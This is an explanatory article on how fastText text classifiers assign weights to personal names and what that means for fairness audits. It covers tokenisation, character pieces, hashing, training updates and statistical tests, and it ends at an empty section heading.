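# FastText and similar text classifiers: how they learn personal names, and what this means for fairness

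## What a fastText classifier is and why names in its input matter

FastText is an open-source software library for sorting texts into categories and for representing words as lists of numbers. Facebook's AI research laboratory released it in 2016, and it runs quickly on ordinary computers. Many of its input texts contain personal names. Shapiro (2020), in *Small Business Classification By Name*, trained a fastText model to predict a company's line of business from its name alone, and warned that such a model may label "Daniel's Gems" a jeweller and "Sandy's Gems" a homecraft shop, even though only the given name differs.

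The problem is hard to avoid here because small firms often have given names in their business names and are often missing from the industry databases that cover large companies. A supplier that wants to sort its customers by trade may have only the names on its invoices.

### From a text to a label

Text classification means assigning a document to one or more categories, or labels. The labels might be "spam" and "not spam", the possible scores of a product review, or the languages that messages are written in. Programmers usually use machine learning instead of writing the rules themselves. They collect documents whose labels they already know, and a training procedure adjusts a model until its output fits those examples. fastText's *Text classification* tutorial does this with 15,404 tagged questions about cooking, 3,000 of which it keeps back as a test. The first model, on default settings,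 correctly tags a question about banana bread as "baking" but wrongly tags one about putting knives in the dishwasher as "food-safety". Its top tag is correct for 12.4% of the test questions. Cleaner text, more passes through the examples, larger adjustments and word pairs raise that to 59.9%.

The simplest way to prepare a text for such a model is to count its words and ignore their order, which produces a bag of words. "Sandy pays Daniel" and "Daniel pays Sandy" produce the same bag. To keep some of the order, programmers can add sequences of neighbouring words, called word n-grams, so that "Daniel's Gems" yields the two single words and the pair. Each word or sequence that the model treats as a separate item is called a feature.

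A linear classifier holds one weight for every combination of feature and label. To classify a text, it adds up the weights of the features present for each label and picks the label with the highest total. If "gems" often occurred with jewellers in the training examples, it adds to the total for "Jeweller", and "Sandy's" adds to the total for "Homecraft" in the same way if it often occurred with craft shops, whatever the other words are. The classifier does not distinguish between a word that describes the trade and one that happens to be the owner's name.

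In plain linear classifiers, what training establishes about one label doesn't carry over to another. When there are many labels, those with few examples therefore get poor weights. Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, addressed this by putting word vectors between the words and the labels. A word vector, or embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word, typically ten to a few hundred numbers long. Words with similar effects on the task tend to have similar vectors.

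A fastText classifier looks up the vector of each feature in the text, averages those vectors, and scores the average against every label. It then converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the word vectors and the label weights together. Grave (2016) explained in *Releasing fastText* that all the labels share the same averaged representation, so what the model learns about a word from one category is available to the others.

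A name affects the average most in short texts. If the model uses only single words, a given name makes up half of the average for a two-word business name, but only one five-hundredth for a 500-word news article that mentions it once.

### Why it spread, and how its accuracy compares now

FastText's main attraction was its speed. Joulin and colleagues trained the classifier on more than a billion words in under ten minutes on a standard multicore processor. For one set of Amazon reviews, a single pass through the training data took ten seconds, compared with seven hours for the deepest neural network in the comparison, even though that network ran on a graphics card.

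FastText lost very little accuracy in exchange. Joulin and colleagues found that, with word pairs, it beat a well-known character-based network on all eight standard datasets. It stayed within three percentage points of a much deeper network and beat it on one dataset. However, the researchers doubted whether simple tasks such as telling good reviews from bad ones were a good test of deep networks.

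Those comparisons are now out of date. In 2018 Google introduced BERT, a neural network that learns from a large body of unlabelled text and represents each word in context. *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (Scherp, Diera and colleagues, 2022), a review since expanded to cover methods up to May 2026, compares fastText with BERT. The table gives the percentage of test documents that each method labelled correctly. The middle column is for a support vector machine, an older kind of linear classifier, using weighted word counts.

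| Dataset | fastText | Linear classifier on word counts | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, 20 topics | 79.4 | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| Reuters news, 8 topics | 96.1 | 97.5 | 98.0 |
| Reuters news, 52 topics | 92.8 | 94.7 | 96.2 |
| Medical abstracts, 23 diseases | 57.7 | 67.4 | 71.5 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 75.1 | 76.4 | 86.6 |

FastText scores lower than both BERT and the older linear method on all five datasets, which are small compared with the data it was built for. It trails BERT by two points on the easiest task and by nearly fourteen on the medical abstracts. On a larger collection of Amazon reviews, *An Extensive Evaluation of Machine Learning and Deep Learning Approaches* (2026) reports 95% accuracy for fastText after less than three and a half minutes of training. FastText was the fastest model in that study but the second least accurate, ahead of only a basic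 recurrent network.

### Two things called fastText

The name fastText also covers a second method, which is easy to confuse with the first. *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016) described a way to learn word vectors from unlabeled text. The method goes through a large corpus, such as Wikipedia, and adjusts each word's vector so that it predicts nearby words. Its use of spelling was new. Each word's vector is the sum of vectors for the whole word and for the runs of three to six characters inside it, with markers for the word's start and end. "Where" shares pieces with words that contain "whe" or "ere", for example. A word that never occurred in the corpus still gets a vector from its pieces.

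The fastText library has separate commands for the classifier, which is trained on labelled examples and outputs labels, and the word-vector method, which is trained on raw text alone and outputs vectors for use in other tasks. The fastText website offers pretrained vectors for 157 languages. A user can load these into the classifier as a starting point and can also turn on character pieces, but Joulin and colleagues trained their classifier from scratch on whole words and word sequences.

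Even specialists sometimes confuse the fastText classifier with the fastText method for learning word vectors. Scherp and colleagues describe the classifier as a linear layer on top of pretrained vectors, but Joulin and colleagues say that theirs uses no pretrained vectors. *An Extensive Evaluation of Machine Learning and Deep Learning Approaches* says the classifier was designed to use character pieces, but these come from the word-vector method.

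To find the source of a name's influence, an auditor needs to know whether the classifier was trained from scratch or started from pretrained vectors. In a model trained from scratch, the influence must come from the labelled examples. The only "Ximena" in the data may have run a bakery, and the model in effect memorised that one shop. Or many different women's names may have occurred with craft shops more often than men's names did, and the model learned a similar association for each of them. A model that starts from pretrained vectors has another possible source, since the vector for "Ximena" already reflects the words that appeared near the name in web pages and encyclopaedia articles unrelated to business licences.

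### A retired tool in daily use

The library's last numbered release was in April 2020. Meta archived the code repository in March 2024, making it read-only. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists more than 26,000 stars and 555 open issues for the repository.

People still use fastText. Statistics Spain, the national statistics office, put a fastText tool named CodIA into service on 15 January 2025 (Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues, 2025, *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning*). CodIA takes a short description of what a business does and returns one or more of 664 official activity codes. This is close to Shapiro's task, except that the input is a description rather than the firm's name. The tool handled more than 20,000 requests in its first 20 days.

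The office's reasons for choosing fastText explain much of why it is still used. The office had little computing power and a deadline. Its staff expected models like BERT and large language models adapted to the task to be more accurate but to need much more computing power, and they saw a confidentiality problem in asking a general-purpose chatbot. They also thought that BERT's use of context would help less with descriptions of one to ten words. The final model trained on a laptop in under ten minutes. It chose the right code for 69% of test descriptions, and for 53% once Barragán and colleagues added difficult queries sent in by the public. They started it from pretrained Spanish vectors, so it can inherit associations from other text.

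The largest volumes of text that fastText classifies are in filters that select web pages for training language models. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) scores each page with ten fastText classifiers. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a project to build a Turkish language model, used a BERT model to label examples and then trained fastText to reproduce those labels, because fastText could process about 8,880 documents a second, compared with 96.5 for BERT.

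### Names as proxies

Personal names identify people and also place them in categories that matter in a given society, such as sex, religion or descent, as Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*. This second function makes a name a proxy, a feature that stands in for a protected attribute without stating it. A business classifier may have no field for the owner's gender, but its output can still vary with gender because owners' names do.

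A name is an imperfect proxy for gender or race. Parents tend to give the names Andrea and Nicola to boys in Italy and to girls in Germany, and "Sandy" in Shapiro's example could be a man. Gautam and colleagues cite a study that compared software's guesses of gender and race from names with what nearly 20,000 people who had published social science articles reported about themselves. Overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86% across tools. The software for race and ethnicity misclassified 55–75% of people who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African, but fewer than 10% of those who identified as white, Chinese or Korean.

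These errors weaken some conclusions about a classifier more than others. An auditor can test whether the output depends on the name by replacing "Daniel's" with "Sandy's" and comparing the labels, which doesn't require knowing anyone's actual gender. But testing whether the classifier works less well for women than for men requires knowing who the women are, and if the auditor guesses this from names, errors in the guesses will affect the audit's results.

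Rare names are another difficulty. In a century of first names from Israel's population register, under 3% of the distinct names had more than 100 bearers, but 91% of people had one of those names. If other countries are even roughly similar, a classifier's training data will contain plenty of examples of a few names and only one or two examples of many others. The weights for those rare names will depend on which businesses happened to be in the data.

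### What would count as fair

One definition of fairness, from *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), is that any two people who are similar with respect to the task should be classified similarly. Somebody has to decide what "similar" means. For a business classifier, the natural choice is to count two shops as similar if they sell the same goods, whoever owns them. "Daniel's Gems" and "Sandy's Gems" must then get the same label.

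Fairness can also be defined in terms of groups. The simplest version, statistical parity, requires that each group receive a given outcome at the same rate. In the loan example of *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026), this means equal acceptance rates across demographic groups, while individual fairness means that two applicants who match on what is relevant to the loan get the same decision. The paper treats the two as complementary, but meeting one does not guarantee the other. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) gives the example of predicted student grades, where changing the predictions so that men and women have identical distributions can move the predicted grades of two students with similar test scores further apart.

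A classifier can label shops with men's and women's names at equal rates and still make errors because of names. Suppose a city has 100 gem shops with women's names and 100 with men's, and the classifier labels 80 in each group as jewellers. The rates are equal, yet all 40 errors could be due to particular names that happened to occur with other trades in the training data. Conversely, if women in that city run more craft shops than men, even a classifier that ignores names will give the two groups the label "Homecraft" at different rates. Whether that difference is a fault depends on what the labels are for.

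*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes allocational harm, where a system distributes resources or opportunities such as credit or jobs unfairly between social groups, from representational harm, where it demeans a group, shows it in a less favourable light or fails to recognise that it exists. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives the example of image searches for "doctor" that return more men than women as representational harm. If a lender set credit terms by predicted business type, the wrong label could cost Sandy money. If the label only appeared in a public directory, Sandy might lose nothing measurable, but the directory would still present women's businesses as hobbies. Shapiro worries about both kinds of harm, warning of fines for discrimination and of labels that follow geographic stereotypes, but cites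 no case of a regulator fining anyone over such a model.

Of the 146 papers on bias in language technology that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. A label that changes when the name changes is evidence that the classifier relies on the name, but showing that someone lost a loan or a contract requires records of what people did with the labels.

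## How a name enters the score

A fastText classifier computes its label probabilities with a single formula, which Joulin and colleagues write as

softmax(BAx)

Here x is the text, A is a table with one vector per feature, and B is a table with one row of numbers per label.

The computation runs from right to left. The list x has one entry for each feature in the model, equal to the number of times the feature occurs in the text divided by the total number of features in the text. A name that occurs three times is therefore counted three times. For "Daniel's Gems", the entries for "Daniel's" and "Gems" are one-half each and all the others are zero. (FastText also counts an end-of-line token as a feature, which the examples here leave out.) Multiplying A by x gives the average of the text's feature vectors, and multiplying B by that average gives one score per label. The softmax function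 then raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which produces probabilities that add up to one.

The blog post *fastText* (2020) tests this formula against the library. It trains a model on the cooking questions from fastText's tutorial, with 8,926 distinct words, 100 numbers per word and 669 labels. It then recomputes the probabilities for "What's the purpose of bread?" from A and B alone. The eight highest match the library's output to within one millionth. They also match for a second model that uses word pairs and a third that uses pieces of words. Anyone who has the model file can therefore calculate exactly how a name affected a prediction.

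### Folding away the hidden layer

The average vector in the middle of the computation, called the hidden layer, is hard to interpret, because none of its 100 numbers corresponds to a label. Zolotov and Kung (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier*, proved that the classifier can do without it. Suppose a text has N features with vectors a₁ to a_N. The scores are

B × (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) / N = (Ba₁ + Ba₂ + … + Ba_N) / N

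The model averages the vectors and then multiplies by B, but multiplying each vector by B first and then averaging gives the same result, because both operations are linear. Each product Ba is a list with one number per label. A classifier that stores these lists needs no hidden layer and gives every text the same probabilities as the original. The proof covers only single words, but the same step works for word sequences and pieces of words because they enter the same average.

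For a name, the list Ba is its name weight, the amount that the name adds to or subtracts from each label's score before averaging over the text. If the name weight of "Daniel's" is 1.4 for "Jeweller" and 0.4 for "Homecraft", then in a two-word text the name adds exactly 0.7 to the "Jeweller" score and 0.2 to the "Homecraft" score. In larger neural networks, a name has no such fixed weight, because a word's effect depends on the words around it.

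Zolotov and Kung also showed that subtracting the same amount from all of a word's label weights leaves every probability unchanged, since softmax cancels it out, so only the differences between the weights matter. Weights of 1.4 and 0.4, for example, have the same effect as weights of 1.0 and 0. A name's large positive weight for the label "Jeweller" therefore means little until an auditor has checked that the name doesn't raise every other label just as much. With two labels, the auditor only needs to subtract one weight from the other. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) uses this difference to find the most influential words in a two-label fastText classifier. With many labels, an auditor can subtract the average of the name's weights from each of them to see which labels the name favours.

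With many labels, the version without a hidden layer is much larger, although Zolotov and Kung expected it to be easier to train because it is simpler. The cooking model has fewer than a million numbers in A and B together. The folded version would have nearly six million, one for each pairing of its 8,926 words with its 669 labels. The hidden layer also restricts what the model can learn about a name. All 669 of a name's weights derive from the same 100 numbers, so training cannot set them independently, and a name that raises one label's score also tends to raise the scores of labels with similar rows in B. Folding is therefore most useful for interpreting a trained model.

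### Reading a name weight from a trained model

fastText's *Python module* documentation page lists all the functions needed to compute a name weight. The first line below looks up the name's features, the second adds their vectors, and the third multiplies the sum by B.

```python
pieces, rows = model.get_subwords("Daniel's")
vector = sum(model.get_input_vector(r) for r in rows)
weights = model.get_output_matrix() @ vector
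for label, weight in zip(model.labels, weights):
    print(label, weight)
```

If the model only uses whole words, the list of rows has a single entry. If the list is empty, the model has no features for the name, so there is nothing to compute. The code needs an uncompressed model file.

An easy mistake is to use the function get_word_vector instead. In Facebook's published source code, this function returns the average of a word's pieces, whereas the classifier counts each piece as a separate feature of the text. The two agree for a model without pieces, but otherwise get_word_vector understates the name weight by a factor equal to the number of features in the name, which is 19 for "Daniel" at the lengths discussed below.

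The code above would also print a number beside every label for a model trained with hierarchical softmax, but the numbers would be wrong. FastText offers this faster method for models with many labels. It arranges the labels as the leaves of a binary tree and computes a probability at each fork, so the rows of B belong to the forks instead of the labels. An auditor of such a model has to work out the name's effect at each fork on the way to a label, or change the name and compare the output.

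### What counts as the same name

FastText splits text into words crudely and gives each distinct word its own vector. In Facebook's code, a word ends at a space, a tab, a line break or one of a few control characters. The code keeps punctuation and capital letters as they are, so "Daniel", "daniel", "DANIEL", "Daniel's" and "Daniel," are five different words with unrelated vectors. A model can associate "Daniel's" with jewellers without having learned anything about "Daniel".

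FastText can treat names that look alike as different words. "Daniel's" with a straight apostrophe is a different word from "Daniel's" with a curly one. Unicode, the standard for representing text on computers, has two encodings for "é", so "José" can be two words that look identical. FastText also does not split words at spaces outside the basic character set, such as the non-breaking spaces common on web pages. If one of these stands between "Daniel's" and "Gems", the whole business name becomes a single word.

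Most users clean the text first, and their choices determine what happens to a name. The command in fastText's classification tutorial converts everything to lower case and puts spaces around several punctuation marks, including the apostrophe. On the cooking questions, this reduced the number of distinct words from 14,598 to 9,012 and raised the share of correct top tags by four percentage points. The blog post uses a slightly different rule that separates hyphens but not apostrophes. The table shows the resulting words, separated by vertical strokes.

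| Cleaning | Daniel's Gems | Anne-Marie O'Brien |
|---|---|---|
| None | Daniel's ∣ Gems | Anne-Marie ∣ O'Brien |
| Tutorial's rule | daniel ∣ ' ∣ s ∣ gems | anne-marie ∣ o ∣ ' ∣ brien |
| Blog post's rule | daniel's ∣ gems | anne ∣ - ∣ marie ∣ o'brien |

Under the tutorial's rule, "daniel" makes up a quarter of the average for "Daniel's Gems" instead of half. Its vector also reflects every spelling of the name in the training data, so it depends less on any single business. But the rule also makes "o" a separate word that O'Brien, O'Connor and O'Neill share, and the model can give it a weight that applies to many Irish surnames at once.

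The cleaning must be the same in training and in use. If a developer trains on lower-case text and an operator later submits "Daniel's Gems" as typed, the model has no vector for either word.

### First name plus surname

When wordNgrams is set to 2, fastText adds every pair of neighbouring words as a feature. "Maria Lopez Bakery" then has five features: the three words, "Maria Lopez" and "Lopez Bakery". Four of the five contain part of the owner's name. Order matters within a pair, so "Lopez Maria" would be a different feature. When wordNgrams is set to 3, the model keeps the pairs and adds sequences of three words.

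Many people are called Maria and many are called Lopez, but a local business register may contain only one Maria Lopez, so the pair can identify a person when neither word does alone. Pairs also make a name's effect harder to measure, because the weight of a pair such as "Lopez Bakery" reflects both the name and the trade. An auditor who wants the name's full effect in a particular text also has to add the weights of all the pairs that contain it.

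### Pieces of a name

When a user turns on character pieces, or character n-grams, fastText marks the start of each word with `<` and its end with `>`, so that a piece at the edge of a word differs from the same letters in the middle. With lengths of three to six, "Daniel" has 18 pieces:

| Length | Pieces of "Daniel" |
|---|---|
| 3 | `<Da` `Dan` `ani` `nie` `iel` `el>` |
| 4 | `<Dan` `Dani` `anie` `niel` `iel>` |
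| 5 | `<Dani` `Danie` `aniel` `niel>` |
| 6 | `<Danie` `Daniel` `aniel>` |

The whole word "Daniel" also has its own vector, which together with its 18 character pieces makes 19 features. "Daniela" shares 14 of those pieces, all except the four that end in the marker `>`. It also has pieces such as `la>`, which it shares with "Gabriela" and "Pamela". A classifier with character pieces can therefore attach a weight to a typical ending of women's names, or to a surname ending common in one country, and apply it to people whose names were not in its training data.

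Pieces also change how much of the average a name takes up. Facebook's code divides by the number of features, not the number of words, so long words count for more than short ones. "Gems" has 11 features at these lengths. In a text containing only "Gems" and a name, "Daniel" has 19 of the 30 features, or 63% of the average. "Li" has only four features and makes up 27%, while "Christopher" has 39 and makes up 78%. A larger share doesn't necessarily mean a larger effect, since the pieces of a long name may have weights near zero or cancel out. Still, name length varies between cultures, and people who turn on this setting to handle spelling mistakes probably don't have that in mind.

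### The default settings

The classifier uses character pieces only if the user asks for them, because the library's two modes have different defaults, as fastText's Python documentation shows:

| Setting | Classifier (supervised) | Word vectors (unsupervised) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest character n-gram (minn) | 0 | 3 |
| Longest character n-gram (maxn) | 0 | 6 |
| Minimum word count (minCount) | 1 | 5 |
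| Longest word n-gram (wordNgrams) | 1 | 1 |
| Numbers per vector (dim) | 100 | 100 |

The source code may explain why some descriptions of the classifier wrongly include character pieces. Facebook's settings file first sets three values to 3, 6 and 5, then changes them to 0, 0 and 1 a few lines later if the user has asked for a classifier. Someone who reads only the first block will get the wrong values for the classifier.

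The minimum count sets how often a name must occur in the training text to get its own vector. It is five in the word-vector mode but one in the classifier, so even the name Ximena, which occurs only once in the training data, has its own entry in table A.

Developers often change these defaults. A trained model keeps its settings, and an auditor can read them in Python as model.minn, model.maxn, model.minCount and model.wordNgrams. It makes sense to check them first, because they determine which features a name has.

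### Shared buckets

FastText stores whole words and n-grams differently. It keeps words in a dictionary with room for 30 million entries and compares the actual strings, so two different words never share a vector. To save memory, it doesn't store the strings of word sequences and character pieces. A hash function converts each of these n-grams into a number, and n-grams whose numbers leave the same remainder when divided by the number of buckets share a vector. fastText's *List of options* gives a default of 2,000,000 buckets, including for the classifier, but the program sets the number to zero if the user has turned on neither word sequences nor character pieces. A classifier on default settings uses neither, so it has no buckets and no collisions.

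When two n-grams fall into the same bucket, they share one vector, so the model cannot tell them apart. Suppose "Maria Lopez" occurs once in the training data and happens to share a bucket with "fresh flowers", which occurs 500 times. The occurrences of "fresh flowers" will largely determine the shared vector, which will then push the classification of Maria Lopez's bakery towards "Florist". This push has nothing to do with Maria Lopez or with anyone of a similar background. Word pairs and character pieces use the same buckets, so a pair can also collide with a fragment of an unrelated word.

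N-grams share buckets more often when the training text contains more distinct n-grams. If the hash function spreads them evenly, the chance that a given n-gram shares its bucket with at least one other is about 1 − e^(−K/M), where K is the number of distinct n-grams and M is the number of buckets. With 2 million buckets, the chance is 5% for 100,000 n-grams, 39% for 1 million and over 99% for 10 million. Joulin and colleagues used 10 million buckets for word pairs and 100 million for longer sequences, while one example in fastText's tutorial uses only 200,000.

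Collisions depend essentially arbitrarily on spelling, so they don't systematically favour one group's names. However, they affect rare names more than common ones, because a rare n-gram has little influence on a vector that it shares. To find out which n-grams share a bucket, an auditor has to rehash every n-gram in the training text. The blog post includes Python code for this, but it only works for word pairs, not longer sequences, because it reduces the hash to a bucket number before adding the third word, whereas Facebook's code keeps the full hash.

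### Names the model has never encountered

An out-of-vocabulary name is one that did not appear in the training text or appeared fewer times than the minimum count. How fastText handles such a name depends on its settings.

If both character pieces and word sequences are off, FastText skips an unknown name and leaves it out of the average. This differs slightly from treating the name as neutral. If "Ximena's" is unknown in "Ximena's Gems", "Gems" alone determines the score, whereas a known name with a weight of zero would halve it.

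If word sequences are on, an unknown name has no vector of its own, but it forms pairs with its neighbours. Facebook's code hashes every word before it builds the pairs, even words that are not in the dictionary, so "Ximena's Gems" maps to a bucket. That bucket may hold only the small random values from the start of training, or the trained vector of an unrelated n-gram. The blog post correctly says that a model with word pairs has no meaningful representation of an unknown word itself, but it does not account for these pairs.

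The same code runs during training, so raising the minimum count does not fully keep rare names out. The minimum applies only to single words. With a minimum of 5, a name that occurs twice loses its own vector, but the word pairs that contain it still go into buckets and receive weights.

If character pieces are on, the classifier adds up the vectors of the unknown name's pieces, as in the word-vector method of Bojanowski and colleagues, but then divides by the number of features in the whole text. Only the vector for the whole word is missing. If "Daniel" was in the training data, 14 of the 22 pieces of "Daniela" would come from it. According to the comments in Docs.rs' *fasttext 0.8.0*, a Rust version of the library, it likewise skips unknown words when maxn is 0 and computes their pieces when maxn is higher.

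Pretrained vectors change which names count as unknown. When a developer loads them, fastText adds every word in the file to the dictionary, so a name that never occurs in the labelled examples can have a vector learned entirely from other text. Compressing a model with a limit on its features can also make a name from the training data unknown, because fastText keeps only the features with the longest vectors.

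### Why short texts are the most exposed

Suppose a classifier has only two labels, "Jeweller" and "Homecraft", and uses single words as features. It has learned the following invented weights, each of which is a word's "Jeweller" score minus its "Homecraft" score.

- Gems: +2.0
- Daniel's: +1.0
- Sandy's: −3.0

For "Daniel's Gems" the weights add up to 3.0 and average 1.5. With two labels, softmax turns an average difference d into a jeweller probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), which is 0.82 here. For "Sandy's Gems" the average is −0.5 and the probability is 0.38, so changing the owner's name changes the predicted label from jeweller to homecraft.

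Now suppose the text also includes an eight-word description, such as a list of the shop's products, whose weights add up to +6.0. The table compares this with an eight-word description that gives no information about the trade and whose weights add up to zero.

| Text | Average for Daniel's | Average for Sandy's | Jeweller probability, Daniel's | Jeweller probability, Sandy's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
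| Two-word name only | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Plus eight words that suggest a jeweller | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Plus eight neutral words | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

In a ten-word text, changing the name moves the average by 0.4, compared with 2.0 in the two-word text. With the informative description, both shops get the label "Jeweller". With the neutral one, Sandy's shop is still labelled a homecraft shop, although the two probabilities are much closer together.

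So a longer text does not by itself keep the name from changing the label. Dividing all the scores by a larger number brings them closer together but leaves their order unchanged, as Zolotov and Kung prove in a lemma. With these weights, the label depends on the name whenever the other words add up to more than −1.0 and less than +3.0, however many words there are. "Gems" alone gives +2.0, which is inside that range, and the informative description takes the total to +8.0, which is well outside it. The name is most likely to decide the label in short texts, because they contain few other words and those words often provide little evidence for any label.

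A change in probability can matter even when the label stays the same. If an office sends every business with a probability below 0.7 to a clerk for checking, then in the second row of the table the clerk would check Sandy's shop but not Daniel's. In a 500-word text, the same change of name would move the average by only 0.008 and the probability by at most 0.2 percentage points, so very few texts would cross the threshold.

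## How training turns a name into evidence for a label

The last example used invented weights for "Daniel's" and "Sandy's". In a real classifier, training sets the weights by going through the labelled examples one at a time and making a small correction after each. The correction rule is simple enough to work through by hand, and it explains how a name that occurs only once can end up with a large weight.

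### One correction, factor by factor

FastText measures its error on an example with a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. After each example, training changes the numbers in tables A and B slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss.

Take a text with N features, and let a be the vector of one of them, such as a name. Let bₖ be the row of B for label k, pₖ the probability of that label, and tₖ a number that is 1 for the correct label and 0 for all others. The loss changes with the score of label k at the rate pₖ − tₖ. That score changes with a at the rate bₖ/N, because a makes up one Nth of the average. Multiplying the two rates, adding up over the labels and stepping downhill gives

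a ← a + (η / N) × Σₖ (tₖ − pₖ) bₖ

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. Facebook's code follows this formula line by line.

The prediction error, tₖ − pₖ, is positive for the correct label and negative for the rest. If the model already gives "Bakery" a probability of 0.99 for a bakery, the error is 0.01 and the name's vector hardly moves. If it gives 0.1, the error is 0.9 and the vector moves much further.

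The name's vector moves towards the row of B for the correct label and away from the rows for the other labels, most strongly from those to which the model gave high probability. Facebook's code starts B at zero and the feature vectors at small random values, so the first example changes only B. Later examples change both tables. Every example changes every row of B, but a name's vector changes only when the example contains that name.

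The learning rate falls linearly from its starting value, η, to zero over training. Joulin and colleagues chose starting values between 0.05 and 0.5 for their sentiment tests and made five passes through the data. The code reads the training file in order, without shuffling it, so a name's position in the file has a small effect. With five passes on a single processor thread, the learning rates for an example on the first line add up to 3η, compared with 2η for one on the last line.

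During training, fastText divides the update to each word's vector by the number of words in the text, so each word's vector changes more when the text is short. With the same error, a two-word business name moves the vectors of its words 250 times as far as a 500-word article does. FastText also averages the word vectors when it classifies a text, so a name has more influence on the prediction in a short text.

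With two labels, the effect on the name weight is easy to state. Holding B fixed, the name's weight for the correct label, minus its weight for the other, grows by

(η / N) × (1 − p) × (squared distance between the two rows of B)

None of these factors can be negative, so the push is always towards the example's label. With more than two labels, the weight for the correct label rises relative to an average of the other weights. Labels that the model gave a higher probability count for more in that average.

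### Why one example is enough

Each training example applies the same correction to every feature in its text. If "Ximena's Oven" has the label "Bakery", both words are corrected equally, because it takes other examples to show which word predicts the label. "Oven" may also occur in the names of kitchen fitters and repair firms, whose labels lead to different corrections. If "Ximena's" occurs nowhere else, all its corrections come from this one bakery.

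Each further pass through the data repeats the push. The table shows how the weight of a one-off name grows in a two-word text when there are two labels. The calculation uses a learning rate of 0.5 and a squared distance of 4 between the label rows, with both of these and the other word's weight held constant. Each weight is the weight for the correct label minus the weight for the other label.

| Weight of the other word | Name's weight after 1 pass | After 5 passes | After 25 passes |
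|---|---|---|---|
| +4 (points to the correct label) | 0.12 | 0.54 | 1.91 |
| 0 (uninformative) | 0.50 | 1.97 | 4.89 |
| −4 (points to the wrong label) | 0.88 | 3.75 | 8.39 |

In a real run the learning rate falls and the label rows move, so the numbers would differ, but the order of the rows follows from the prediction error. A name gains the least weight when the rest of the text already predicts the label, and the most when the rest of the text is misleading. Suppose "Ximena's Gems" is labelled "Bakery" in the training data, either because a bakery trades under that name or because a clerk entered the wrong code for a jeweller. "Gems" points to "Jeweller", so the error stays large and the name's weight towards "Bakery" keeps growing. By the sixth pass the name outweighs "Gems", and the model predicts "Bakery" for this example. If a different Ximena later registers "Ximena's Jewellery",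 and "Jewellery" has the same weight as "Gems", the model will label that shop a bakery too.

The standard loss does nothing to discourage this. Joulin and colleagues minimise the average of −log p over the training examples, with no term for the size of the weights. Many linear classifiers add such a term, for example the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a constant. A large weight then has to reduce the loss by more than it adds in penalty, which is hard for a name that appears in only one example. In fastText, the push shrinks as the prediction improves but never reaches zero, because softmax never gives any label a probability of exactly 1. A one-off name's weight stays limited mainly because training stops. The extra passes and larger steps that improved accuracy on fastText's cooking questions also give such names more weight.

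Word pairs add to the effect. In "Maria Lopez Bakery", the pairs "Maria Lopez" and "Lopez Bakery" may both be unique to that business, and each gets its own full update. Training on several threads also adds some randomness, because the threads update the same tables at the same time. Two runs on the same file can therefore give the same name somewhat different weights.

### How many names predict a label by chance

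A name seen once always has perfect label skew, meaning that it occurs with only one label. A name seen several times can also have perfect skew by chance, but this becomes less likely the more often it occurs. In a set of 70,863 business names from Vancouver, 9,438 (13.3%) belong to contractors. If owners' names have nothing to do with their trades, a name seen twice has a probability of 0.133 × 0.133, or 1.77%, of occurring with contractors both times. About 177 of 10,000 such names would therefore look like perfect evidence for "Contractor", compared with about three of 10,000 names seen four times each.

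That counts only one label. The Vancouver data has 66 business types, and if the other 65 were all equally common, about 116 more of the names seen twice would have the same business type both times. If some of those types were more common than others, the number would be higher.

Most names in a large collection are rare. *What's in a Name?* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) found 21 million distinct first names among more than 100 million Yahoo users. Over 72% of those names occurred once, 10% twice and 4% three times. If 10,000 names unrelated to trade followed that pattern, about 980 of them would occur only with contractors, and 98% of those 980 would occur just once. The share of one-off names in a fastText dictionary is probably lower, since fastText would split names that contain spaces, such as "Ana Carolina", and about a third of the Yahoo names do.

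A measure of correlation that ignores the number of occurrences cannot separate these accidents from real patterns. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, point out that a strict ranking of words by how strongly they go with a label returns words that appear only once. They propose a test that takes the count into account:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times a word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carries no information about the label. A larger z means stronger evidence of a real correlation. Gardner and colleagues test thousands of words at once, so they divide their permitted error rate of 1% by the number of words. With 10,000 names, the permitted error rate for each is one in a million, and z has to exceed 4.75.

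The table applies the test to names that occur only with contractors, next to the exact probability of such a record.

| Occurrences, all with contractors | z | Exact probability by chance | Expected among 10,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 13.3% | 1,332 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.8% | 177 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 7 | 6.7 | 0.00007% | 0.007 |

A name that occurs four times, always with contractors, passes the test, even though about three in 10,000 names with four occurrences would show this pattern by chance. The formula replaces the exact binomial distribution with a normal curve, and Gardner and colleagues note that this works only for large counts. For rare names, an auditor should calculate the exact probability. By that calculation, a name here needs at least seven occurrences, all with contractors, to pass. Training has no such threshold and gives weight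 to a name after one occurrence.

Many rare names get a weight by accident, but the weight has no effect until the name appears again. These weights can still mislead a developer. If one owner's businesses appear in both the training and the test data, the memorised name will raise the measured accuracy without making the classifier any better at labelling other owners' businesses.

### When the labels follow group lines

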